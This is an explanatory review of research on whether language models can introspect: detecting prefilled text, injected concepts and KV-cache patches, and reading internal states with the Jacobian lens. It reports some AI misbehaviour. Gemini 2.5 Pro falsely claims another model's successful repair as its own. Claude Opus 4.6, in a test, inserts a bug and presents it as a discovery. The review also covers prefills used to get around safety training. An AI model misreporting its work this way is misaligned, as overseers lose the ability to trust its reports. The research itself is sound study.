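A prefill can make the role label conflict with other evidence about who wrote a text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted text arguing for the other option and afterwards asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from elsewhere.

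When answering immediately, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on whether they appeared as reasoning, as the start of an answer or as a whole earlier turn. It produced no false positives, so its balanced accuracy was between 55% and 68%. It did considerably better when it could reason before answering.

Opus had written the inserted text itself, in a separate session where the experimenters asked it to argue for the option it didn't favour, so "not me" was correct only in the sense that Opus hadn't generated the text in that conversation. When the experimenters gave Opus five of its ordinary answers to imitate while writing the insertions, it later detected at most 6% of them. When another model rephrased the insertions, the odds of detection rose nearly fivefold. Opus was evidently relying on how the text was written.

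Opus's explanations suggest the same. When reasoning had been inserted, Opus mentioned an odd structure in 97% of the explanations that Wang and colleagues classified, usually a visible tag that it rarely writes when answering casual questions. When the start of an answer had been inserted, it mentioned a voice that didn't sound like its own in 77%. In a separate test with longer transcripts, a software fault left hidden tags in some messages, and Opus cited these as evidence too. Removing them changed its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on one set of chats.

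Some models, mainly Gemini and GPT-5.2, were also more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a record of a successful software repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said the work was its own, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." It had no such memory, only the record in its context and the activations it had computed while reading that record.

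## Comparing an output with the intention behind it

A model asked whether it wrote a piece of text can judge by the style or by the label on the turn. Its cache may also hold a record of what it was about to write before each word appeared. If a later position compared the actual word with that record, the model could deny writing the word because the two didn't match, much as people notice a slip of the tongue.

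"Intention" here means only a state that comes before an output and makes the model likely to produce it. Such states must exist, since the network computes its predictions from its internal states. It is less clear whether the model relies on these states when it later answers whether it produced the output.

### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey tested this on Claude models with a short conversation:

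1. The user asks what word the model thinks about when it reads a certain line, and tells it to answer immediately. The line is an ordinary sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly."
2. The experimenter fills in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. The user asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"
4. The model replies in at most 20 tokens, and another model judges whether it claims the word or disowns it.

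When a word such as "bread" is inserted into a model's response, the model usually says it did not mean to say it. Lindsey then used concept injection to add a vector for "bread" to the activations over the sentence before the word. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread". The vector comes from a model about to talk about bread, so it may encode a readiness to talk about bread as well as the concept.

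Lindsey calls this injection retroactive, although it doesn't change anything in the past. The model has to process the whole conversation to answer the last question, and the program adds the vector while the model is processing the sentence. This changes the keys and values cached for the sentence, and whatever later positions compute from them, but not the tokens.

The experiment used 50 random pairs of sentence and word. Lindsey measured the apology rate A, the share of replies that disowned the word, and compared models by

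reduction = min(A_none, A_other) − A_match

where A_none is the rate without an injection, A_other the rate with a vector for some other random word, and A_match the rate with the matching vector. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had the largest reductions, and many other models had smaller ones.

However, the figure for each model is the largest reduction found across five injection strengths and many layers. A rate near 50% measured on 50 trials has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the largest of many measured reductions would probably be above zero even if the injection did nothing. The small reductions in other models are therefore weak evidence. The result for Opus 4.1 is stronger because the reduction appeared within a particular range of layers, centred slightly over halfway through the model.

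### What the controls exclude

| Control | Result in Opus 4.1 | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Inject a vector for a different word before the prefill | Apologies fell less than with the matching word | Any disturbance makes the model accept the word |
| Inject the matching vector after the prefill, on the user's question about it | No similar fall in apologies | The vector makes the model claim "bread" whenever it is active |

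Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence during an injection, in case the vector had overwritten the text. In a related experiment, Opus 4.1 could both copy out a sentence and name the injected concept at moderate injection strengths.

That leaves at least three explanations:

- **Stored intention:** the model consults a record of what it was about to say, and the injection falsifies the record.
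- **Recomputation:** the model works out afresh what it would have said.
- **Fit with the prompt:** the model checks whether "bread" suits the sentence, and the injection makes the sentence seem related to bread.

Lindsey describes a spectrum from stored intention to recomputation, and a model could use any layer in between. The injection is evidence against recomputation from the tokens alone, because the tokens didn't change. But the model could still have recomputed its answer from the middle-layer activations at the sentence, which the injection did change.

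None of the controls rules out fit with the prompt as an explanation. In an online discussion of Lindsey's paper, one reader suggested that the injection makes the model less certain that the sentence is unrelated to bread, until it tries to explain the connection. The copying test doesn't rule this out, because a model could copy a sentence about a clock perfectly while its activations also linked the sentence to bread.

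The difference between layers is more informative. In the related experiment, the user's prompt was the same but the model gave its own answer. Injections about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1 worked best there, so an injection at that depth makes the model likely to answer "bread". But injections at that depth did not work well for making the model accept a prefilled "bread" as intended. They should have if the model had compared the word with its finished prediction. The comparison apparently uses something from an earlier layer, which might be a half-formed plan or just a representation of what the sentence is about.

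Lindsey concludes that different mechanisms support different introspective reports. Llama models show a similar contrast. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials of the test for injected thoughts, while the 70-billion-weight model in the same family can sometimes report a prefill. But the models and methods both differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

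A cleaner test would change the activations only at the last position before the answer, where the network predicts the answer's first word, and leave the sentence's activations unchanged. If the model then labelled "bread" as intended, that judgement would have to depend on a state computed on the way to answering. If it still labelled the word as unintended, the result would be harder to interpret, because the relevant plan might be stored in the sentence's activations.

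Lindsey suggests that attention heads called concordance heads could make the comparison. The query would represent the word in the text, and the key would represent what the network had been about to output. When the two matched, the head would attend strongly to the earlier position, and later layers could use that signal to produce the answer "yes, I meant it". Such heads would be useful whoever wrote the text, because knowing how likely recent words were helps a model predict the next ones. They might be particularly useful in chat models, since people often use prefills to get around safety training.

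### Settling on a topic

A model's intention could also cover a whole answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey studied this in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with eight pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting"), and the other named one ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). The remaining seven pairs covered sports, chemical elements, art forms, technologies, historical figures, philosophers and inventions.

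In this study, the instruct model and its base version each answered every open prompt 50 times. In all eight domains, the instruct model chose its most common topic more often and used fewer different topics. Semantic entropy here means the spread of answers over topics. For example, a model that chose pizza 45 times and sushi five times would have a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats, while one that chose ten foods equally often would have 2.30 nats.

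The instruct model leans strongly toward one topic before its first token, but Asvin G. and Lindsey's description of it as committing to a topic is slightly too strong. All 50 answers begin from the same tokens and therefore from the same internal state, yet five are about sushi, so that state can't contain a final decision to write about pizza. The sampler's random draws determine whether each answer follows the leaning. A model that judged authorship by comparing its answer with this leaning might wrongly conclude that it didn't write the sushi answers.

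Counting topics also doesn't show when the leaning arises. A model might write "The food I've chosen is" before computing anything about which food, and still choose pizza nearly every time. Other work that Asvin G. and Lindsey cite is better evidence of planning. Dong and colleagues found that activations at the prompt contain information about features of the coming answer, such as its length. In an earlier study of Claude writing verse, Lindsey and other researchers found that the model chose the last word of a line before writing the rest of the line.

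### Openings that go against the plan

To see what happens when an answer differs from what the model was inclined to write, Asvin G. and Lindsey took the first few tokens of the model's own answer to each specific prompt, such as "Haggis is" for "Describe haggis", and prefilled them after either that prompt or the open one, "Think of a food". The model would have written those words anyway after the specific prompt, but would probably have chosen something else after the open one.

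They sampled ten continuations in each condition and averaged the entropy over tokens 6 to 300. The instruct model's entropy was higher after the open prompt in all eight domains, so a prefill that went against its leaning left it less certain for a long stretch of text. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the prefill narrowed a choice that had been wide open.

The same model wrote the prefill in both conditions, so a difference in authorship can't explain the result. How unlikely the opening is might explain it. "Haggis" is an improbable first word for an answer about any food, which would tend to raise the model's entropy even if the network didn't compare the opening with a stored plan.

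The two prompts may also lead to different kinds of answer, and an instruct model might be less certain how to continue after the open prompt, regardless of the opening. A useful comparison would use openings that are equally surprising to the model but differ in whether they match the topic it was leaning towards.

### Swapping the question in the cache

Asvin G. and Lindsey then asked Llama for an explicit verdict. They told it in a system message that there was a 50% chance researchers had written the start of its response. It had to answer the question, analyse its answer for signs of prefilling, and finish with "PREFILLED" or "NOT PREFILLED".

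Before the verdict, the experimenters patched the KV cache by replacing the keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the other prompt in the pair. In the most revealing version, they did this after the model had finished its answer and just before it began its analysis, so the patch did not change the answer's activations.

| Answer on the page | User's prompt | Keys and values substituted | Verdict before patching | Verdict after patching |
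|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own choice, such as pizza | "Think of a food…" | From "Describe haggis…" | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| A prefilled "Haggis is", then the model's continuation | "Think of a food…" | From "Describe haggis…" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

Patching produced a false positive in all eight domains for at least one starting point. Starting at the first token of the answer did so in five.

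To test the opposite effect, Asvin G. and Lindsey used the five domains in which the model reliably detected short prefills: food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology. Before patching, the model gave "PREFILLED" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After patching, it fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and to below 0.01 for the other four.

The same substitution pushed the verdict in opposite directions depending on the answer, so the verdict must depend on how the answer relates to something at the user's tokens. The substitution can't have worked just by disturbing the network or by making one verdict more likely in general.

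The late patch also counts against one explanation based on surprise, that the verdict reversed because of a change in the record of how well the answer fitted the network's predictions. Any such record was in the answer's own keys and values, which the patch didn't change.

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested surprise more directly by splitting the effect of the patch into two parts. At each layer, they computed what attention would return with the original keys and values (K, V) and with the substituted ones (K′, V′), and took the difference:

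Δ = Attention(q; K′, V′) − Attention(q; K, V)

Let P be the projection onto the directions they had found for entropy and surprise. When they added only PΔ to the original attention output, the verdict was the same as without the patch. When they added only the remainder, Δ − PΔ, the verdict changed as much as with the full patch. They conclude that the explicit comparison doesn't go through the representations of surprise.

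This is good evidence that the model doesn't read a surprise signal from the user's tokens, but weaker evidence about what happens in later layers. Information about haggis could enter through the other directions and then produce a surprise signal in a later layer, when the network compares it with the answer. Ruling this out would require removing the surprise directions from all later layers while the model produces its verdict.

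### A stored plan, or just the question?

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the user's tokens as the place where the model stores its intent. But those tokens also contain the question, so replacing all their keys and values affects the verdict in much the same way as replacing the question's words. In one case, the model then has an answer about pizza to a request for a description of haggis, which is a good reason to suspect tampering. In the other, "Haggis is" becomes a normal way to begin the answer. A model that kept no record of its plans and only checked whether answers matched questions would give the same verdicts after patching.

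The verdicts before patching are harder to explain this way. Haggis is a food, so it fits the open prompt, yet Llama reported a prefill. That verdict might have depended on Llama's leaning towards some other food, on a fresh computation of what it would have chosen, or on the abrupt opening. In one published transcript, Llama begins its own answer to a similar open prompt with "The concept I've chosen to explain is", whereas "Haggis is" comes from an answer to someone who had already named the topic.

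Lindsey's injection is better in this respect because it leaves the prompt's tokens and its lower layers unchanged. Another approach would be to train Llama to prefer haggis and repeat the test with the same open prompt. If Llama stopped reporting "Haggis is" as a prefill, its verdict would depend on its own dispositions and not only on the question. Either a stored intention or recomputation could still explain that result.

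Recomputing an answer from the question can explain much of the behaviour that looks like sticking to a plan. Wang and colleagues found that models often returned to their usual preference after a prefill that contradicted it, without saying that anyone had tampered with their text. Those preferences were stable, so a model could easily reach its usual answer again.

They also found that returning to the usual answer and disowning the text were only loosely connected. When a complete earlier turn was inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer without disowning the text in 28% of trials, and disowned the text without returning to its usual answer in 4%. When only the start of an answer was inserted, the figures were 12% and 28%.

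If models compared text with an intention, they should disown text more often when it argues against their preference than when it argues for it. Wang and colleagues found this in three of the four models that detected prefills better than chance, where the odds of detection were 1.7 to 3.7 times as high. The odds that a model returned to its usual answer increased much more, to 6.5 to 32.4 times as high across all eight models. So conflict with a model's preference contributes to detection, but it mostly affects what the model says next.

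In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open models Lindsey's question after prefills had led them to answer harmful requests. When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models still described an average of 25.3% of the responses as intended. Qwen3-14B did best, describing 12.7% of these responses and about 87% of its ordinary ones as intended.

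When models disowned a response, they mostly cited safety or their practice of refusing such requests. In the six models that Nguyen and colleagues edited, weakening the internal direction associated with refusal almost eliminated the difference between prefilled and ordinary responses. This suggests the models were judging whether the response was something they would say, which they could do by reading it. But removing a random direction also reduced the difference in most cases, so general damage to the models may explain some of the effect.

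The wording of the question mattered as well. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, three of the Qwen models almost always said no, with or without a prefill. Training models to answer the question about intention correctly didn't improve their answers about tampering. A general record of "what I was about to write" should help with both questions. (The question about intention is also less clear here than with a single word like "bread", because the model had written most of the harmful response itself after the prefill.)

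### Invented reasons

In Lindsey's two published examples, the injected model accepted the word as its own and then explained why the sentence had made it think of it. One explanation was plausible and stated confidently. In the other, the model tried to connect the sentence with bread, recognised that the connection was bizarre, and withdrew it. Neither explanation could be right, because an experimenter had inserted the word.

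A model's claim that it meant to say a word can therefore depend on an internal state even when the reason it gives does not. Once the model has written that it meant to say "bread", it has to continue the text consistently with that claim, and inventing a connection to explain the word is a natural way to continue. The internal state behind the claim may represent the topic without recording where it came from.

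Lederman and Mahowald found that large open models could often detect that a concept had been injected without being able to identify it. The models then tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple. Here too, part of the report depended on the internal state and the model filled in the rest.

The model withdrew its explanation when it couldn't find a relation between the sentence and bread. This fits the reader's suggestion that injection makes a sentence seem vaguely related to bread, but it would also fit a stored intention that the model later overruled because of the text. The scoring doesn't distinguish these two explanations, because Lindsey didn't count a reply as an apology if it first claimed the word and then withdrew the claim.

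Llama's explanations of its verdicts need similar caution. In another published transcript, it correctly reported a prefill in an answer about a colour, saying that the first sentence was a little more poetic than its usual tone. The system message had told it to look for changes of style. The patching experiments show that verdicts on this task can depend on the user's tokens even when the answer stays the same, so an explanation based on style may leave out what decided the verdict.

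### Whether a plan represents the model

Suppose a model stores a plan to write about pizza and later consults it. The plan qualifies as a self-model if it changes with what the model is disposed to write and the model uses it to report whether it intended an answer. The plan needn't represent the model as having it, since the stored state might represent only pizza and not "I am going to write about pizza".

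Research on unspoken concepts makes it plausible that a model could compare its output with a plan without representing the plan as its own. Anthropic describes a small set of activation patterns in Claude, each linked to a particular word, that can be active without the model outputting that word. If a plan consisted of the pattern for "pizza", a concordance head could compare it with the word the model wrote and check whether the two topics match. Forward models in the brain make a similar comparison without representing whose movements they are predicting.

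When a model reports "I meant to say that", it attributes the word to itself. But the "I" could come from the question "Did you mean to say that?", with the internal comparison supplying only the yes or no.

An experimenter could test whether the comparison is specific to the model by giving the unrelated word to another character. In a conversation, Anna might ask Ben what word a sentence brings to mind, and Ben might answer "bread". The experimenter would inject the "bread" vector at the sentence and ask the model whether Ben had meant to say the word. If the injection made the model accept Ben's word as readily as its own, the mechanism would be a general way of judging whether a speaker's words fit what came before. If the injection changed only the model's judgement of its own word, the network would have to be treating the assistant's states differently from those it represents for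 other people. Lindsey lists as an open question how far models tie particular internal states to the assistant, as distinct from the user or anyone else in the text.

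## Reporting internal states that were never written down

In the prefill experiments, models judged a word that was already in the text, but in Lindsey's injected-thought experiment, the main version of concept injection described earlier, the model has to report a state that hasn't produced any text yet.

Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best settings. Injections worked best about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the production Claude models never claimed to detect one, which would be unlikely if their false-alarm rate were above 3%. At a rate of 3% or lower, if half of all trials had injections, a claim of detection would be right at least 87% of the time (0.20 out of 0.20 + 0.03). Denials would be much less reliable, since 44% of them would be wrong if the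 model denied an injection on all the other trials.

### The first word of the reply

The text before the reply is the same with and without an injection, so a difference in the first word can't come from the model reading its own output. Suppose the vector is for "dust" and the reply begins "Yes, I detect an injected thought about". The later words can draw on the "Yes", but the text so far doesn't mention dust, so the model can't get the concept's name from it either. The vector could still supply the name directly, which is the problem of causal bypassing.

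In one of Lindsey's failed trials, Opus 4.1 based its report of an injection on its own output rather than its internal state. After an injection of "amphitheaters" in a later layer, the model denied detecting a thought, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, remarked that this was odd, and then reported an injection. Lindsey's scoring excludes such reports.

Most trials failed in other ways. The model usually did not report weak injections, and strong ones took over the reply. At intermediate strengths, the concept sometimes affected the wording of a denial. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

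A push towards the word "dust" might also lead the model to claim a detection because that is the easiest way to mention dust. To test this, Lindsey told Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention dust either way. It still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. Describing the experiment to the model has a larger effect on the results. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of "yes" from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies looked like reports of the injected concept.

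### Releasing a default "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers, detects injected concepts. They injected each of 500 concepts at layer 37 and broke the output of later MLPs into features, patterns of activity that are easier to interpret than single neurons. Two groups of features mattered for detection.

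The first group, called gates, promotes the answer "No". Gates are most active when there is no injection, and many respond to text before or within negative answers. The second group, called evidence carriers, sits mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each carrier becomes more active as the activations move in a particular direction, and together the carriers suppress the gates. Some carriers are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and abrupt transitions in text.

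A simplified case shows why the network needs both groups. Let x be the size of an injection along one direction, which can be positive or negative. One carrier responds with max(0, x) and another with max(0, −x). If a gate has resting activity b, and each carrier reduces it, the gate's activity is

g = b − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = b − |x|

until it reaches zero. The gate therefore falls whichever way the injection pushes, though each carrier responds to only one side. Gemma's strongest gate shows this pattern, an upside-down V.

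Macar and colleagues tested the circuit by changing its parts. When they returned the 200 strongest gates to their uninjected values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' injected values into runs without an injection, the model claimed a detection in up to 25.1% of trials. Returning the carriers to their uninjected values roughly doubled the activity of the strongest gate. Changing the features that most strongly promoted "Yes" made almost no difference, so an injection seems to trigger detection by removing a push towards "No".

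This doesn't fully answer the objection that injections make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. If the same gates supported "no" to "Is the Earth flat?", suppressing them would affect that answer too. Better evidence comes from subtracting one concept's vector from another's and injecting the difference in both directions. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, the model could detect at most one of the two injections. For pairs of easily detected concepts, it detected both 23.3% of the time.

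### Preference training and refusal

Gemma's base version reported detecting an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B to find out which stage of training changes this. The base model and the SFT checkpoint, which was trained to imitate example answers, both gave many false alarms. The false alarms fell to about zero after direct preference optimization (DPO).

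They then gave the SFT checkpoint several kinds of further training and measured the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate:

| Further training | Detection minus false alarms, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Favour the better answer in each pair (DPO) | +14.4 |
| DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| Imitate only the better answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

A negative score means the model claimed detections more often without an injection than with one. The ability seems to depend on the contrast between a better and a worse answer, since imitating the better answers alone didn't help. The subject of the training examples mattered much less. Removing any one subject area left the effect in place, so the ability doesn't seem to depend on lessons about introspection. Macar and colleagues didn't find out how preference training produces the gates.

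Training an assistant can also suppress these reports, because models taught to refuse some requests often learn to deny having thoughts as well. Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, then tested the altered model with weaker injections than before. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If half the trials had injections, about 90% of the model's claims to detect one would be right. The gates remained after this change, so refusal and the default "no" appear to suppress reports separately.

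They also trained a single extra vector on examples of correct reports about 400 concepts. On 100 other concepts, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms. It worked even for injections in layers after the vector, and the same layers remained important. This suggests the vector mostly strengthened an ability Gemma already had, although the examples did teach it what kind of report to give.

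### Naming the concept

Detecting an injection and naming it rely on largely different parts of Gemma. Macar and colleagues isolated the naming step by starting the model's reply with a claim of detection and letting it fill in the concept. Naming improved as they moved the injection towards the last layers, whereas detection was best when the injection was in the middle layers. Returning the gates to their uninjected values removed about three quarters of the detections but reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

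Lederman and Mahowald go further and argue that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They injected 821 concepts into two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" seems to be its default word, because Qwen also gives it a probability of 97% when asked to name any word.

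Three further experiments separated detection from naming:

- They replaced the model's "Ok." before the question with the concept's name, such as "Bread." This improved naming more than detection at every layer they tested, and caused no false alarms in trials without an injection.
- They stopped the injection before the reply began. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers.
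- They counted words before the concept's name. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words on average, and right ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

The "Bread." experiment combines the two routes to a report. The model could take the name from the text, but the text alone never led it to claim an injection. The timing is consistent with the model tending to write "apple" unless the vector has enough time to push it towards the right word.

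These results are good evidence that detection and naming are separate, but weaker evidence that detection ignores content altogether. In Gemma, "trees" triggered detection 97% of the time and "monuments" never did. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice", and that random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to have any effect. So the detector responds to some contents more than others, but its output may not identify which one was present.

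The detector is also less reliable than the absence of false alarms suggests. At one setting where Qwen's detection seemed most specific to itself, the injected model said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. When Lederman and Mahowald asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, the model answered "yes" in 16.3% of coherent replies. An injection clearly makes the model more willing to accept strange claims, but both rates were below its rate of detecting injections, so this willingness doesn't explain the whole effect.

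### A signal behind a denial

A model's activations can contain a sign of an injection even when its output denies one. In one experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and removed it before asking about it. When the prompt gave no background information, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then used the logit lens, which applies the network's final scoring matrix to its earlier layers. A difference between trials with and without injections appeared at around layer 48 of 64, peaked near layer 60, and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

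Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% after an injection, compared with only 0.8% when there was no injection. A document of the same length about gardening helped much less. But in Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so adding one isn't a general way to bring out the signal.

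Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their models. When a model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and then fell in the last layers. On ordinary questions whose answer was "no", injections lowered this ratio. Gemma's gates might explain the fall, but nobody has shown that the same circuit operates in these models.

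A high score for "yes" in a middle layer is an intermediate result, and the final answer also depends on what the later layers add, so the score doesn't show that Qwen knows about the injection and hides it. Under some prompts, injections also shifted the answers to misleading factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, more than they shifted the answers about injections. Judged by the three conditions for a self-model, the signal carries information and tracks the injection, but the model barely uses it under the default prompt.

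Late layers also held information about which concept had been injected. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues listed nine concepts and asked for the number of the correct one, these layers identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Identification worked best under a prompt where detection was at chance, whereas Qwen3-235B detected an injection but wrongly named an apple. The earlier objection about effects that persist in the cache applies here too.

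### Whether an anomaly detector is a self-model

Gemma's detector meets the three conditions in the same minimal sense as the crude rule about large activations discussed earlier. The gates carry information about the network's activations, change when an injection disturbs those activations, and affect the report.

That information is harder to identify. It might be that something has altered the network's activations, or only that something doesn't fit the context. The carriers that respond to interjections support the second reading, as does the earlier finding that models reported injections when a prompt merely told them they were obsessed with a concept. But an out-of-place "Bread." in the model's own turn caused no false alarms, so not every oddity triggers a report. Telling a model it is obsessed may change its activations throughout a conversation, while a single odd word has a briefer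 effect.

Recording the gates during the obsession prompt would help show what they detect. If the prompt suppressed them as an injection does, they would be detecting unusual activations whatever the cause. That would still be information about the network's own state, but the claim that a researcher had injected a thought would come from the story in the prompt.

The detector doesn't seem to depend on the model speaking as the assistant. Macar and colleagues swapped the roles so that the user was asked about injections, and Gemma still detected some of them without false alarms. It made many false claims, however, when they gave the characters names or framed the exchange as a story. The same circuit can apparently support a report by whichever speaker is asked, which is evidence against a dedicated representation of the assistant's own mind.

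### The Jacobian lens

An anomaly signal provides little evidence about what else a network could report. Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic studied that larger question in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their method, the Jacobian lens, identifies the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it gives the effect of a small change to each number in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t on each number in the final layer, at the same position or a later one (t′). The researchers averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts:

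J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The norm step rescales the vector, W_U gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged.

Averaging across texts separates a general tendency from an effect specific to one text. If strengthening a pattern raised the score for "spider" by 3 points per unit in one text and 1 point in another, the average slope would be 2. A pattern that raised the score in one text and lowered it equally in another would average zero. The lens is used to find patterns that make a word available for output across many contexts, even if the model never outputs that word in the text being examined.

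### Reportable states that do other work

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the states they can build from a few of these word patterns. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 patterns are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in activations. Yet changing them alters what the model reports and how it reasons.

Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

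The researchers split a concept's vector into the part inside the J-space, which the lens can read, and the rest. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variation but had a much larger effect on the model's answers. To test this, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped one concept for another. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the rest at the same overall strength.

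Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on the patterns it can report. When asked to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez. After researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Information about the language was available for both tasks, but only the question about authors relied on the reportable version.

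The lens also suggests where a wrong guess in an injection experiment might come from. When the researchers started Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim of detection, the concept it was most likely to name was "elephant". The lens had already found "elephant" while the model was reading the question. Injecting the pattern for "lightning" at the user's message made the model name lightning instead, though it had not written the word earlier in its reply. So "elephant" may have been a report of something already active without being injected. Qwen's guess of "apple" may have a different source, since Lederman and Mahowald's logit lens found no unusual probability of "apple" while Qwen read their question without an injection.

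### Traces of self-monitoring

Most of what the lens finds is about the topic, such as spiders or Spanish. After post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, the lens also finds words that seem to assess what the assistant is doing.

| Situation | Words the lens finds after post-training | Comparison with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant plays another character | "disclaimer", "fictional" | Neither word ranks highly |
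| A prefill makes the assistant choose an option it disprefers | "BUT" | Much weaker |
| The instructions forbid thinking about a concept while copying a sentence | A word beginning "fail" in 93% of trials, "damn" in 82% | 17% and 30% |

The "BUT" is the most interesting case for self-modelling. It was much weaker after factual errors or after choices that contradicted another person's preferences, so it seems to depend on what the assistant itself prefers. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the prefilled choice. The signal may carry information about a conflict between the prefill and the model's own dispositions, but there is little evidence that the model uses it. To test whether the signal tracks those dispositions, researchers could retrain the model to prefer the other option and see whether the "BUT" then appeared after the opposite prefill.

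"Damn" is harder to interpret. It might reflect a failure to suppress the thought, or just be a word associated with being told not to think about something. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were too few successful suppressions for comparison. Gurnee and colleagues call their reading tentative because they haven't shown that the failure causes the word.

A third kind of trace concerns the model's own actions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. This could be the model's assessment of its own plan, but the same pattern might appear if the model were reading about someone else inserting a bug.

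### Doubts about the workspace

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace broadcasts it to the brain's many specialised processes. Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond and published their comments as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

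Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, welcome the parallel but list important differences. In the brain, a stimulus enters the workspace abruptly, and recurrent loops then sustain it. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass, although its layers and its written output may partly make up for this. Experiments run after their first draft found that the model settles fairly abruptly on one of two readings of an ambiguous word, which partly answers their objection. Dehaene and Naccache also distinguish availability for reasoning from self-monitoring, and they want tests of whether the J-space encodes confidence, errors and the limits of the model's knowledge.

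Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, accept that some representations have a privileged role but are less sure that these form a single system. Separate mechanisms might make one set of states available for arithmetic and another for fiction. The lens would still group the two sets together, because it selects states by their effects on later words. This selection method also makes it less surprising that the selected states have wide effects.

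Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, and has reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. But he regards the lens as an approximation of that memory. Many concepts don't correspond to a single token, so the lens will miss some and sometimes show words that aren't there. These errors matter more when researchers use the lens to change activations than when they only use it to read them.

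These doubts do not undermine the spider experiment, in which changing an unwritten intermediate step changed the answer accordingly. But they weaken any inference from having a workspace to having a self. A working memory could hold "spider" and "eight" without containing anything about the network itself, so evidence for self-modelling has to come from what the memory contains and how the network uses that information.

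### When a self-description mentions loops

Models also produce long descriptions of their own processing. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to narrate its stream of consciousness, "thinking" appeared in the lens output at 58% of the points they checked. Removing the strongest J-space patterns made the narration more mechanical. Doing so had a similar effect on descriptions of how a person feels when opening a letter, so those patterns support accounts of experience in general, not just the model's accounts of itself.

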